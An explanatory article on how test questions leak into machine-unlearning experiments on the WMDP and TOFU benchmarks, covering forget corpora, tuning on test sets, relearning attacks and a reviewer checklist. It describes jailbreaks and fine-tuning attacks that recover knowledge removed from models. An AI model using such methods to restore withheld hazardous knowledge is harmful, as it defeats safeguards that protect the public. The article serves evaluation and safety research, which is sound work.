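# Overlap between forget sets and evaluation questions in machine unlearning experiments

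## How an unlearning experiment works and how its test questions get into it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from the start. A language model stores what it has learned across billions of numerical weights, and developers cannot easily identify the few that hold one person's address or one laboratory protocol. They therefore train the model a little further to try to undo the earlier learning, then ask it questions to check whether that worked.

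Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, trace machine unlearning to privacy regulation and the need to remove particular training examples from systems already in use. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a person request the deletion of their personal data, but a model trained on that data may still repeat it. Retraining from scratch without the data would solve this, but it is far too expensive for a large model, so researchers look for cheaper procedures that achieve nearly the same result.

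The other purpose is safety. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a user who finds the right prompt can get past a model's refusal and extract knowledge the model was trained to withhold. If unlearning has removed that knowledge, even a successful jailbreak can't extract it. This approach is meant for providers who keep the weights private and can run the unlearning before they serve the model.

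Two benchmarks dominate unlearning experiments. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, simulates deleting records. It consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests the removal of hazardous knowledge. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, according to *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared code library and comparison of methods. Researchers apply WMDP to off-the-shelf models.

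### From forget corpus to attack

A study begins with a forget corpus, the text or question-answer pairs on which the unlearning method trains. It also uses a retain set, material the model should still know afterwards, which may be used in training, scoring or both. For a hazardous subject, the forget corpus might be virology papers and the retain set part of Wikipedia. Many papers call the forget corpus the "forget set", but others use that term for the questions that test forgetting, so a reviewer should check which meaning applies.

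Researchers then usually run the unlearning method many times to tune its settings, such as the learning rate, the weight on each part of the loss and when to stop. With the wrong settings, the model forgets nothing or can no longer form a sentence. Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 trials per method. The researchers keep one of the resulting models, test it on the evaluation questions, and report how badly it does, along with some measure of what it has kept. On WMDP, the target is 25% accuracy, the same as guessing among four options. On TOFU, the target is to resemble a model that was never trained on the removed authors.

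Some studies also test the unlearned model with an attack, usually a relearning attack, which means fine-tuning the model on a little data and asking the questions again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Łucki and colleagues in which an unlearned model scored 29.9% on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark. After training on just five samples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it scored before any unlearning. Five samples of other material can hardly have taught it the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must have survived.

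Four methods recur in this literature.

**Gradient ascent** raises the model's prediction loss on the forget corpus. Ordinary training lowers this loss, which is small when the model gives high probability to the right text. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed that gradient ascent used alone soon reduces the model's output to gibberish, because its updates stay at full strength even on examples the model has already unlearned.

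**Gradient difference.** This method adds a counterweight, ordinary training on the retain set. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell$ for the prediction loss on answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ for the strength of each part.

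**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** adapts preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. NPO uses only the worse answers, which it takes from the forget corpus. Its loss depends on the ratio of the probability the model now gives an answer to the probability the original model gave it, and the updates shrink as that ratio falls. Zhang and colleagues added a retain term and got reasonable results on TOFU even when they unlearned half of the data, while earlier methods struggled to unlearn a tenth.

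**RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning)** changes the model's internal activations directly, and the output probabilities change as a result. It pushes the activations at one layer towards a scaled random vector on text from the forget corpus, and keeps them close to the original model's on retain text. Li and colleagues proposed it together with WMDP.

Each of these acts directly on whatever the forget corpus contains. If $D_{\text{forget}}$ includes an evaluation question, the first term of the formula above trains the model to do badly on a question later used to score it.

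### Losing a record and losing a subject

How much that matters depends on what the study set out to remove. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that have long both been called unlearning. Instance-level forgetting should remove the effect of particular training records from the model, while concept-level forgetting should remove a body of knowledge, however anyone asks about it.

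In their illustration, a model has trained on many circles and a few stars, and the forget corpus holds two of the circles and one star. A model retrained without those three examples still recognises the two circles, because it can learn from the many that remain, but it fails on the star. Removing the concept "circle or star" would instead require a model that fails on every circle and every star. Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the forget corpus and $S^{\text{full}}$ every example of the concept in $D$. Instance-level forgetting aims for the model that training on $D \setminus S$ would have produced, while concept-level forgetting aims for the model that training on $D \setminus S^{\text{full}}$ would have produced. The two goals coincide only when the forget corpus contains every example of the concept in the training data.

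A model that has completely lost the effect of a record may still answer a question about it correctly, because a model that never saw the record might have inferred the answer from other material. Whether an answer is right or wrong therefore doesn't establish whether instance-level forgetting has occurred.

Overlap is most damaging when the claim is that a model has unlearned a whole concept. The forget corpus is then only a sample of that concept, and the claim is about the rest of it. A question drawn from the corpus gives almost no evidence for that claim, just as accuracy on training data is weak evidence of accuracy on new data. Li and colleagues recognized this and ruled that a method should have no access to the WMDP questions, because they wanted methods that remove "an entire distribution of hazardous knowledge given limited samples".

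The case is less clear for records. Dorna and colleagues argue that the usual ban on tuning with test data does not carry over to TOFU, or to MUSE, a similar benchmark built on news articles and books. They reason that the target in these benchmarks is a known set of data, so a developer may check the model against that set and refine the unlearning until it works. This is a fair point about deployment, since whoever holds a deletion request can test the record in question before releasing the model. It is a much weaker defence of a paper that ranks methods, because readers want to know how a method will do on the next request, whose records played no part in choosing the settings.

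*From Domains to Instances* (2026) defines instance-level forgetting as the removal of a statement's content, whatever form the statement takes. By that definition, even a record-deletion study needs test questions worded differently from those used in training.

### Three routes for the same questions

An unlearning experiment can use its evaluation questions, or the facts they test, to train the model, to choose settings, or to carry out the attack.

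The most direct form of overlap is training on the evaluation questions themselves. The method has to make the model unlikely to give certain answers to those questions, and it may do so by making the model fail only on their exact wording. The model may still answer paraphrases and other questions on the same subject as well as before. The evaluation cannot detect this because it uses the same questions as the training.

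Using the evaluation questions to choose a method's settings is easier to overlook, because the model is never trained on them. But if a researcher runs a method twenty times, scores every run on the same questions and keeps the one with the lowest score, the questions have still influenced the result. That run scores lowest partly because of real forgetting and partly because the damage to the model happened to affect those particular questions. Multiple-choice questions add to the problem, because a model that answers "A" to everything scores close to 25% with all its knowledge intact, and so does a model that has collapsed. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a comparison of 12 methods, notes that very different behaviours after unlearning can produce the same multiple-choice outcome. Choosing the lowest score therefore cannot favour the behaviour the researcher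 wanted over others that score the same.

Both practices make the unlearning method look better than it is, while using the evaluation questions in an attack makes it look worse. A relearning attack is meant to test whether the knowledge was still in the weights even though ordinary prompts could not retrieve it. If the attacker fine-tunes on the evaluation questions and their answers, accuracy will rise even if no knowledge was left, so knowledge that had been removed will appear to have been only hidden.

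Feng and colleagues first trained a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio test set until it overfitted. They then used seven of the benchmark's questions to search for a string of text that raised this model's accuracy when placed before a question. When they placed the same string before the questions for the ordinary model, which had undergone neither the extra training nor any unlearning, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They attributed the gain to knowledge injected by the prompt, though a better prompt might also have helped the model use partial knowledge it already had. Under either explanation, the 14-point gain cannot be a sign that unlearning failed, because this model had not undergone unlearning.

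Feng and colleagues ran a cleaner second experiment on Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU and so cannot know its invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about those authors, trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and found that accuracy also rose on held-out questions about other authors. The questions evidently contain patterns that reveal answers. Keeping the attack data separate from the evaluation questions is therefore necessary but may not be enough. Dorna and colleagues address this with a comparison model. They retrain the unlearned model on the whole forget corpus and do the same to a model that was never trained on it. They treat only faster recovery by the unlearned model as a sign that knowledge had remained.

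Researchers' incentives also differ. Someone proposing a new unlearning method benefits from the first two faults, while someone proposing a new attack benefits from the last. If a paper contains all of these faults, the errors do not cancel because they affect different numbers.

### An invented plan with all three faults

Suppose a team wants to show that NPO can remove hazardous biology knowledge from a language model. The team runs NPO on WMDP-Bio material in 20 configurations, keeps the model with the lowest WMDP-Bio score, and reports that score. It then attacks the chosen model by fine-tuning it on WMDP-Bio questions and scores it again.

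Here, "material" means the questions with their correct answers, though it could also mean the biology papers that Li and colleagues collected for unlearning. Using the questions this way is plausible, since Feng and colleagues ran NPO on multiple-choice data from WMDP-Bio to compare data formats.

Suppose the original model scores 64%, the best of the 20 runs scores 26%, and the attacked model scores 60%. The team writes that NPO reduces hazardous knowledge to chance level and that the knowledge remains latent and recoverable. A model that has lost the biology would score 26%, then 60% after the attack, because the attack trains it on the test questions and their answers. A model that has lost only the habit of answering these particular questions would also score 26%, then 60% once the attack restored the habit. Both models produce the same three scores, so the scores support neither claim.

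The table shows which pools of questions each stage of the plan should draw on. "Empty" marks a pool that the stage needed but the team never made.

| Stage | Forget corpus free of evaluation questions | Tuning questions | Evaluation questions (WMDP-Bio) | Attack questions | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with NPO | Empty | – | Used: **fault** | – | Forgetting looks deeper than it is |
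| Choice among 20 configurations | – | Empty | Used: **fault** | – | The reported score is too low |
| Scoring the chosen model | – | – | Used: right pool, already spent | – | Inherits both faults above |
| Fine-tuning in the attack | – | – | Used: **fault** | Empty | Lost knowledge looks hidden |
| Scoring after the attack | – | – | Used: right pool, already spent | – | Measures what the attack taught |

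Fixing one row does not fix the others. If the team trains on the biology papers instead, it still uses the evaluation questions to choose among the 20 runs. Li and colleagues also drew the WMDP-Bio questions from those papers, so the same facts can appear in both. If the team also writes separate tuning questions, the reported 26% becomes more believable, but the 60% is still uninformative. Apart from overlap, the rule "keep the lowest score" ignores the retain set, so it could select a model that had collapsed.

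### Methods that fit the test

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave an early general statement of the problem in *Position*, revised in April 2025. They reviewed the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public reading list. Of these, 82% scored their methods on one set of queries about the material to forget and another about the material to keep. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. Papers that used one of the five most common benchmarks drew over 80% of the citations in the sample. The researchers acknowledge that the list may reflect its compiler's tastes. The 82% counts studies that used this test design, but nobody checked how many of them had let the test leak into the method.

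They argue that such benchmarks encourage fitting to the test, for two reasons. First, some good solutions leave the weights unchanged and filter the model's inputs or outputs. Building a filter requires looking at queries, and if a benchmark has no held-out queries, the only ones available are the test's own. Second, the target can be vague. If a benchmark names a topic but supplies no data to unlearn, the test questions become the working definition of what the model should forget.

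Their simplest case is a filter they built themselves for TOFU. Every question-answer pair in TOFU concerns one author and almost always contains the author's full name. The filter searches the question and answer for names on the forget list and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with an apology. It caught every query in the 1% and 5% tasks and 99.7% in the 10% task, where it missed one pair that gave only a surname. It did not harm performance on the retain questions. These results look like nearly perfect unlearning, even though the filter removes no knowledge from the model.

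ECO (embedding-corrupted prompts) uses a classifier to decide whether a query belongs to the forgotten subject. If it does, ECO scrambles the query's numerical form before the model processes it. Thaker and colleagues found that, for WMDP, ECO's developers had trained the classifier on the benchmark's queries and had not used the forget corpus at all. The classifier also relied on an incidental feature of the test format. The testing software opens every item with a line that names its topic, and the retain topics generally included the word "college" while the WMDP topics did not. The classifier was perfectly accurate with that line, but its accuracy fell to 37% without it, which is worse than random guessing. The criticism applies to the first preprint version of ECO, which was the current version when Thaker and colleagues wrote.

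They then tried to do the same thing properly. A classifier that trained on WMDP's text corpora did no better than chance on the questions, probably because scientific articles look nothing like multiple-choice items. So they split the questions in half, trained on one half and tested on the other:

| WMDP accuracy (lower is better) | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 44.0% |
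| RMU, all questions | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Classifier, held-out half | 31.7% | 39.8% |

In biology, the filter matches RMU on questions that were not in its training data. However, it needed hundreds of training questions in the style of the test, and splitting by question can still put one question about a fact in the training set and another about the same fact in the test set. Thaker and colleagues suggest that a company could collect such training data from real user queries after deployment. They would therefore allow methods that learn from queries, but want benchmarks to hold some queries back.

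In the last case, the overlap is easy to see. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, comes with a held-out test set, but two papers claimed success on the same data they had trained on. The paper describing these cases recommends that benchmarks use several question formats, that methods be tested on held-out queries in unfamiliar formats, and that reviewers ask whether a solution would work beyond the published questions. It also proposes keeping the word "unlearning" for the removal of specific training data and calling the removal of a topic "censorship" or "alignment". Two years later, Triantafillou and colleagues proposed almost the reverse, using "unlearning" for concepts and "untraining" for records.

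Later work has followed part of this advice. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the same group, supplies data for relearning attacks at three distances from the forgotten subject, the farthest being Lorem Ipsum. By design, none of this data contains the information needed to answer the evaluation questions. BLUR's subtitle also uses the word "overlap", but there it means knowledge that belongs partly to the forgotten subject and partly to the retained one. Dorna and colleagues noticed that TOFU reuses its training questions in scoring and switched to paraphrases. They left open whether the measures used for tuning must differ from the ones a paper reports.

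*Learning What to Forget* (2026) does keep those measures separate. It chooses its settings by searching on a cheap substitute score, and uses the paraphrased questions and the language model that judges the answers only on the final models. The paper gives cost as the reason, since one full evaluation takes about $180 in judge fees. Only the scores are separate, though, because the search ran on the benchmarks' own forget splits, including TOFU's 10% task.

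Practice has changed little elsewhere. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, October 2026) ranks three levels of test, from lowest to highest: the original forget examples, the same facts in other wordings or languages, and deliberate attempts at recovery. Lizzo and Heck call the lowest level "the current default".

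## Checking a study that uses WMDP

Li and colleagues built WMDP so that a study would train a model to unlearn using scientific papers or technical documents, then test it on exam questions. The separation between training and test material is incomplete, and some studies do not maintain it at all.

### The questions and the rule about them

WMDP has 1,273 four-option questions on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them from threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of what an attacker would have to do, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The set cost over $200,000. Because the questions are public, the writers tried to avoid helping attackers by asking about facts that lead up to the most dangerous knowledge, are closely related to it or form one component of it, rather than about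 that knowledge itself.

To score a model, the testing software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. It counts the most probable letter as the model's answer, so the model cannot decline to answer.

Li and colleagues applied unlearning only to biology and cybersecurity. They doubted that removing chemistry knowledge would be worth the loss of general ability, so WMDP-Chem is mostly used for measurement.

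Li and colleagues don't allow an unlearning method to train on the WMDP questions. This differs from privacy and copyright work. Someone who deletes a customer's records has the records, while a developer who wants to remove hazardous virology has only samples of it. The rule covers only training data, and Li and colleagues still compared the runs of their own hyperparameter search by WMDP accuracy.

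The paper that introduced WMDP reports one experiment that trained on the questions, after unlearning, to try to defeat the paper's own method. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, was trained on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested on the other half. It did only slightly better than guessing. Questions in different halves may test the same fact, a problem that WMDP-Deduped, a smaller set filtered from WMDP, tries to reduce. This overlap does not undermine the result, because shared facts would have raised the probe's score.

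### What the corpora share with the questions

The biology forget corpus is a collection of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. It includes the papers that the question writers used to write WMDP-Bio. A researcher can therefore follow the access rule fully and still train on a sentence that answers a test question.

For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub with keywords such as "fuzzing tutorial" and "network sniffing". They then had a language model, Mixtral, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for technical detail about offensive hacking, and kept those rated 9 or 10. The keywords follow the benchmark's topics, so the corpus and the questions share subjects, but Li and colleagues did not search for the documents that particular questions were based on.

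A model with a low WMDP-Bio score may have lost knowledge of the subject, or only the contents of the papers in the forget set, which the test questions cover. The second explanation is less likely for a low WMDP-Cyber score, because passages in that forget set contain answers to the test questions only by coincidence. Some passages will, since many people document the same popular tools, but a low WMDP-Cyber score is still better evidence than a low WMDP-Bio score that forgetting has spread beyond the forget set.

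If the source papers gave biology a large advantage, unlearning should remove more biology knowledge than cybersecurity knowledge. The table makes a rough comparison using the results for RMU. "Share removed" is the fraction of the model's above-chance accuracy that RMU removed, or (before − after) / (before − 25).

| Model | Biology, before → after | Share removed | Cybersecurity, before → after | Share removed |
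|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 84% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 83% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 89% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 84% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 82% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 79% |

Biology is slightly ahead each time, but sampling error could explain the gaps. The two subjects also differ in other ways, and all three models started with much less knowledge of cybersecurity. Still, a strong effect of the source papers should produce larger gaps than these.

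Li and colleagues also ran experiments in which the forget corpus and the questions came from separate sources. They tried to remove a model's knowledge of physics, law or economics, and tested it with questions from MMLU, a 2020 multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The forget corpora came from openly licensed textbooks, with most of the equations and exercises cut out. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell from 38.8% to 22.2% in physics, from 56.7% to 22.9% in law and from 60.2% to 29% in economics. Nobody wrote the questions from those textbook passages, so unlearning can lower a score to chance even when the forget corpus doesn't include the questions' source documents.

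The unlearning method also lowered accuracy on subjects it should have left alone. Accuracy on jurisprudence, which the law experiment was supposed to preserve, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. In the WMDP runs, the first version of the method reduced Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 22.9%, while its college biology score hardly changed. Virology in MMLU is introductory material that a model should keep. These drops are reassuring about overlap, because they show that the damage isn't confined to the facts in the benchmark, but they are a serious fault for anyone who wants a usable model.

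### The 122 private questions

While assembling the benchmark, Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information and kept them as a private test. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after RMU. When they announced the first release, they made the stronger claim that unlearning had removed the model's knowledge on both sets.

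The private questions are the closest thing WMDP has to a proper held-out test. The drop in accuracy on them counts against the worry that the method had adapted to the particular public questions, because a model that had lost only the answers to those would still have answered the private ones. The drop also supports the idea behind a proxy benchmark, that a model loses hazardous knowledge along with the knowledge closely related to it.

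However, the same experts wrote the private and public questions, from the same threat models and in the same four-option format. If they drew on the same PubMed papers for both sets, the forget corpus may contain the answers to the private questions as well. Testing on the private questions therefore can't distinguish a model that has lost hazardous biology from one that has lost only what is in those papers. It also can't detect a model that fails only on multiple-choice questions.

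The test is also small. With 122 questions and accuracy near 30%, the 95% margin of error is about eight points either way, so results described as "similar" could hide a moderate difference. The test covers only one model and one unlearning method, so a paper on a new method shouldn't cite it as evidence about that method. Other researchers cannot repeat the test on their own methods without access to the questions.

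### Two versions of the benchmark

Results from early 2024 do not match later ones, because both the questions and the method changed within two months of release.

| Zephyr-7B | First release, March 2024 | Revision, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in WMDP | 4,157 | 3,668 |
| Unlearning method | CUT | RMU |
| Biology, before → after | 65.5% → 29.3% | 63.7% → 31.2% |
| Cybersecurity, before → after | 42.9% → 24.9% | 44.0% → 28.2% |
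| MMLU, before → after | 58.5% → 57.0% | 58.1% → 57.1% |

The maintainers explained the change in the project's README, a copy of which is on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. On 23 April 2024 they corrected formatting and character-encoding errors in the questions. They also dropped some cybersecurity questions that were too long to evaluate conveniently and some biology questions that had too little potential for misuse. They credit people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI with pointing out the problem with the biology questions. They had already corrected the order of answer options in WMDP-Cyber on 8 March. The conference version by Li and colleagues has the 3,668 questions, which is the number to expect in a recent study.

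In the same update, the maintainers replaced CUT with RMU, which they described as simpler and about as effective. The change matters a little for overlap because CUT steered the model's activations with a "control vector" made from keywords, and for biology those keywords were the benchmark's own list of question categories. CUT therefore used some information about the test, though far less than the questions themselves would have provided. RMU uses a random vector and needs no keywords.

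The unmodified Zephyr-7B's biology score also fell by 1.8 points between the two versions. Its MMLU score shifted by 0.4 points even though the revision of WMDP did not change MMLU, so some of the movement probably comes from the testing setup. A new method that beats the old CUT figures by a point or two may therefore be no better than CUT.

### Whether the source papers matter

*LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, by Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), provides the best evidence on this. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that works about as well as the whole. Pal and colleagues applied unlearning to Zephyr-7B using random fractions of the WMDP forget corpora and compared the results with those from the full corpora. The table converts the paper's figures, which are given as 100% minus accuracy, back to accuracy.

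| WMDP accuracy (lower is better) | RMU, biology | NPO, biology | RMU, cybersecurity | NPO, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.7% | 64.7% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| Full forget corpus | 30.5% | 25.9% | 26.4% | 31.8% |
| Random 10% | 27.6% | 25.5% | 26.0% | 31.8% |
| Random 5% | 28.0% | 27.5% | 26.7% | 32.8% |

Unlearning with a twentieth of the documents works about as well as using all of them, with little difference in MMLU scores, but the smaller set needs more passes. RMU normally makes a single pass, and with 1% of the corpus it took more than 70 to get similar results. Pal and colleagues also tried three other ways to pick the documents, including one that selects the text the model has memorised best. None of them reliably beat picking at random.

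Training on the questions' exact source papers almost certainly explains little of the drop in accuracy. Suppose each biology question came from one paper, and the model stopped answering correctly only those questions whose papers it had trained on. A random 5% of the corpus would contain the source of about one question in twenty, so accuracy would fall by about two points, from 64.7% to just under 63%. It actually fell to 28%, so almost all of the questions the model lost must have had source papers outside the training data.

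Hugging Face's *WMDP Benchmark* collection, where researchers download the data, lists about 24,500 entries in the biology forget corpus. That is about nineteen for each WMDP-Bio question, so most of them can't be source papers in any useful sense. Even ordinary runs use little of the corpus. Pal and colleagues point out that RMU in its standard WMDP setup uses only the first 600 articles.

Biology papers repeat much of each other's content, so a fact may appear in the 5% even if the paper behind the question doesn't. Pal and colleagues suspect this redundancy explains their result, and expect a smaller effect in a corpus whose documents have less in common. They drew every subset from the WMDP corpora, so they did not test papers that somebody else had collected.

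Their keyword experiment suggests that the facts may hardly matter either. They had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words in a subset most relevant to biosecurity, deleted everything else, and ran RMU on the remaining words for 300 epochs. This produced most of the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy. A string of technical terms contains very little information about how anything works, so if unlearning on it lowers the score, the model has probably learned to fail when that vocabulary appears. The sample outputs fit this explanation, since the unlearned models continue ordinary passages about urinary infections or vaccine research with scraps of punctuation and repeated words.

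The shared source papers are a minor worry for RMU and NPO because both methods are imprecise and affect vocabulary as well as specific facts. A method that removed specific facts and left the vocabulary alone would depend much more on which papers were in the forget set. For such a method, a reviewer should not rely on the coreset result and should ask for a corpus that excludes the source papers.

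Unlearning on a subset may also be more fragile. When Pal and colleagues fine-tuned NPO models on unrelated maths problems, the models that had unlearned a small subset recovered more of their biology knowledge, and did so faster. But a jailbreak attack raised accuracy by about 20 points whether the model had unlearned 5% of the corpus or all of it.

### What current studies train on

Most WMDP studies belong to one of three kinds, according to what they use as the forget corpus.

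Li and colleagues intended studies to train on the released corpora, and a study that does so gets the highest grade. In cybersecurity, its result is reasonable evidence of forgetting beyond the training text. The same is true in biology, with the small reservation about source papers. This grade is based only on the training data, and a study can still lose it if it uses the WMDP questions to choose its settings.

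Other researchers generate questions from the corpora and train on those, as in an appendix to *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). The classifier that Thaker and colleagues trained on the corpora failed because papers differ in style from exam questions, and training on generated questions reduces this difference. It also complies with the access rule, since nobody has to look at the benchmark to write the questions.

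Questions that a language model generates for the forget set may recreate WMDP's own questions. WMDP's writers read biology papers and turned the important facts into questions. A model given the same papers and a similar instruction will often choose the same facts, and may word them in much the same way. The overlap is then closer than with raw papers, because the method trains on the fact in the form the test uses. This practice deserves a middle grade, and a better one in cybersecurity than in biology. A study can improve its grade by comparing the generated questions with WMDP, removing the matches and reporting how many there were. The prompt that generates the questions must not include WMDP questions as examples.

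The lowest grade goes to training on the WMDP questions themselves. *EvoMU*, by Batorski and Swoboda (2026), is a clear recent case. It has a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, invent new loss functions for unlearning. The system starts with ten candidates, trains a model with each, scores the results and returns the scores to the language model, which writes variations on the best. After two rounds it has tried 65 losses. The score that ranks them is

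$$s(\mathcal{L}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Utility} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Forget}$$

where Forget measures how badly the model does on the forget set. In the WMDP experiment that set consists of the WMDP-Bio questions. The loss that won was

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.5\,\Delta_f - \Delta_r$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is the average change from the original model in the log-probability of the correct answer to a WMDP-Bio question, and $\Delta_r$ is the same change for the answers in the retain set. Training lowers the loss, so the first term makes the correct answer to a test question less likely, and the second makes the retain answers more likely.

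With this loss, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 73% to 25% on WMDP-Bio and from 65% to 53% on MMLU. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, reached the same 25% on WMDP-Bio but left only 44% on MMLU. Batorski and Swoboda present this as an improvement over existing losses, which it may be if the other losses were trained on the same questions. But the 25% isn't evidence that the model has forgotten hazardous biology, because training directly made the answers to the test questions less likely, and the search had favoured losses that did this.

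To check for overfitting to a benchmark, Batorski and Swoboda took the loss their search had found on TOFU and applied it unchanged to WMDP. The resulting model scored 33% on WMDP-Bio and 62% on MMLU. If the two halves of the ranking score are simply these fractions, the TOFU loss scores 0.645 and the loss found on WMDP scores 0.64, so searching on the test questions seems to have gained very little here. But training with the TOFU loss also used the WMDP-Bio questions, so this check addresses overlap in the search, not in the training.

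Their relearning attack has a similar difficulty. They fine-tuned each unlearned model for 1,000 steps on a fifth of the forget set, which would be about 255 WMDP-Bio questions, and tracked accuracy on WMDP-Bio. The NPO and SimNPO models regained accuracy quickly, while the EvoMU model stayed almost flat for about 800 steps before it caught up. Batorski and Swoboda conclude that the EvoMU model had forgotten more thoroughly. But memorising those 255 answers would by itself raise a model's accuracy by about 15 points, whatever it knew before. A model that shows no gain after hundreds of steps has probably become hard to train, which is different from having lost the knowledge.

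A better test would have taken almost no extra work. Training with the winning loss runs for 300 steps with one question per step, so unless each step pools several batches, the model saw at most 300 of the 1,273 questions. Reporting accuracy separately on the other thousand or so would have shown whether the forgetting extended to questions not used in training. The search would still have used all 1,273 questions, and some of the other questions would share facts with the 300, but this accuracy would be far more informative than the figure in the paper.

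### What a reviewer should check

1. Find out which dataset the training code loads. On Hugging Face, the questions are in `cais/wmdp` and the biology papers in `cais/wmdp-bio-forget-corpus`. Authors write "WMDP-Bio" for either, and the difference between the best practice and the worst can come down to that one line of code.

2. Check the version. A current study should have 3,668 questions in all and 1,273 in biology, and its authors should have tested the unmodified model themselves. A baseline copied from another paper can be off by as much as the improvement in question.

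3. Ask how many documents the method read and how many passes it made over them. "We trained on the WMDP corpus" may mean 600 articles or 24,500.

4. Ask for biology and cybersecurity results separately. If a method does well in biology and poorly in cybersecurity, it may depend on the source papers, and the authors should repeat the biology run without them or with papers from elsewhere.

5. If the authors trained on generated questions, ask for the instruction they gave the generating model and for the closest matches between its output and WMDP. Reading the top fifty pairs takes less than an hour and is more informative than an average similarity score.

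6. Look at MMLU's virology and computer security scores on their own. The overall MMLU average can stay within a point or two of the original while virology drops to chance.

7. If the WMDP questions played any part in training, treat the WMDP score as a training score and ask for a test on new questions. The authors can write these from material outside the corpus, but they must first confirm that the original model answers them well, since a model cannot forget what it never knew. About 400 questions would bring the margin of error down to between four and five points.

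## Checking a study that uses TOFU

A standard TOFU study uses the same question-answer pairs to teach the model the facts, make it unlearn them and score the result, so it cannot keep its test questions out of the forget corpus as a WMDP study can. There are good reasons for this overlap when the study is about deletion requests, but it limits what readers can conclude from the score.

### One set of pairs, three uses

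Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write TOFU's 200 author profiles. They gave it a birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations for each author and asked for 20 questions with detailed answers. An earlier trial without these attributes produced authors born mostly in the 1970s and book titles that often contained "echoes" and "whispers", so many answers would have been easy to guess.

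TOFU then fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 question-answer pairs for five passes. Each question served as the prompt and only the answer counted towards the loss, so the model learned to produce a particular answer after a particular question. TOFU measured this learning by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the model's answer contains in the same order. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's score from 0.36 to 0.98. The model scored 0.36 before it had encountered the fictitious authors, probably because the answers repeat words from the questions, so a score of 0.36 after unlearning doesn't mean that a third of the knowledge is left.

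A researcher takes the pairs for 2, 10 or 20 authors as the forget corpus, which gives 40, 200 or 400 pairs. The other 3,960, 3,800 or 3,600 pairs form the retain set. After unlearning, the researcher asks the model the questions from the forget corpus. This is still current practice in *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026), which measures forgetting on TOFU by ROUGE-L recall on the forget questions.

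Researchers can't easily hold out other facts about the forgotten authors for evaluation, because the model could have learned about each author only from that author's 20 question-answer pairs. Unless researchers set some of these pairs aside before unlearning, a new question can only reword an old fact or combine several.

### The truth ratio

TOFU's main measure compares how likely the model finds a right answer with how likely it finds wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $c$ be a paraphrase of the correct answer and $w_1, \dots, w_5$ five wrong answers with similar wording. Each answer $a$ gets a score $s(a)$, and the truth ratio $R$ is the average score of the wrong answers divided by the score of the paraphrase:

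$$s(a) = P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}, \qquad R = \frac{s(w_1)+\dots+s(w_5)}{5\,s(c)}$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long.

For example, a question about an invented author, Ilse Varga, might be "What does Ilse Varga's father do for a living?" The stored answer is "Ilse Varga's father works as a beekeeper." The paraphrase is "The father of Ilse Varga keeps bees for a living", and five wrong answers give him other jobs, such as baker or judge. Before unlearning, the model might assign the paraphrase a per-token probability of 0.60 and the wrong answers 0.14, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06, which average 0.10. The truth ratio is then 0.10 / 0.60, or about 0.17, and a low ratio like this means that the model has learned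 the answer. A model not trained on text about Varga might assign 0.20 to the paraphrase and an average of 0.20 to the wrong answers, for a ratio of 1.

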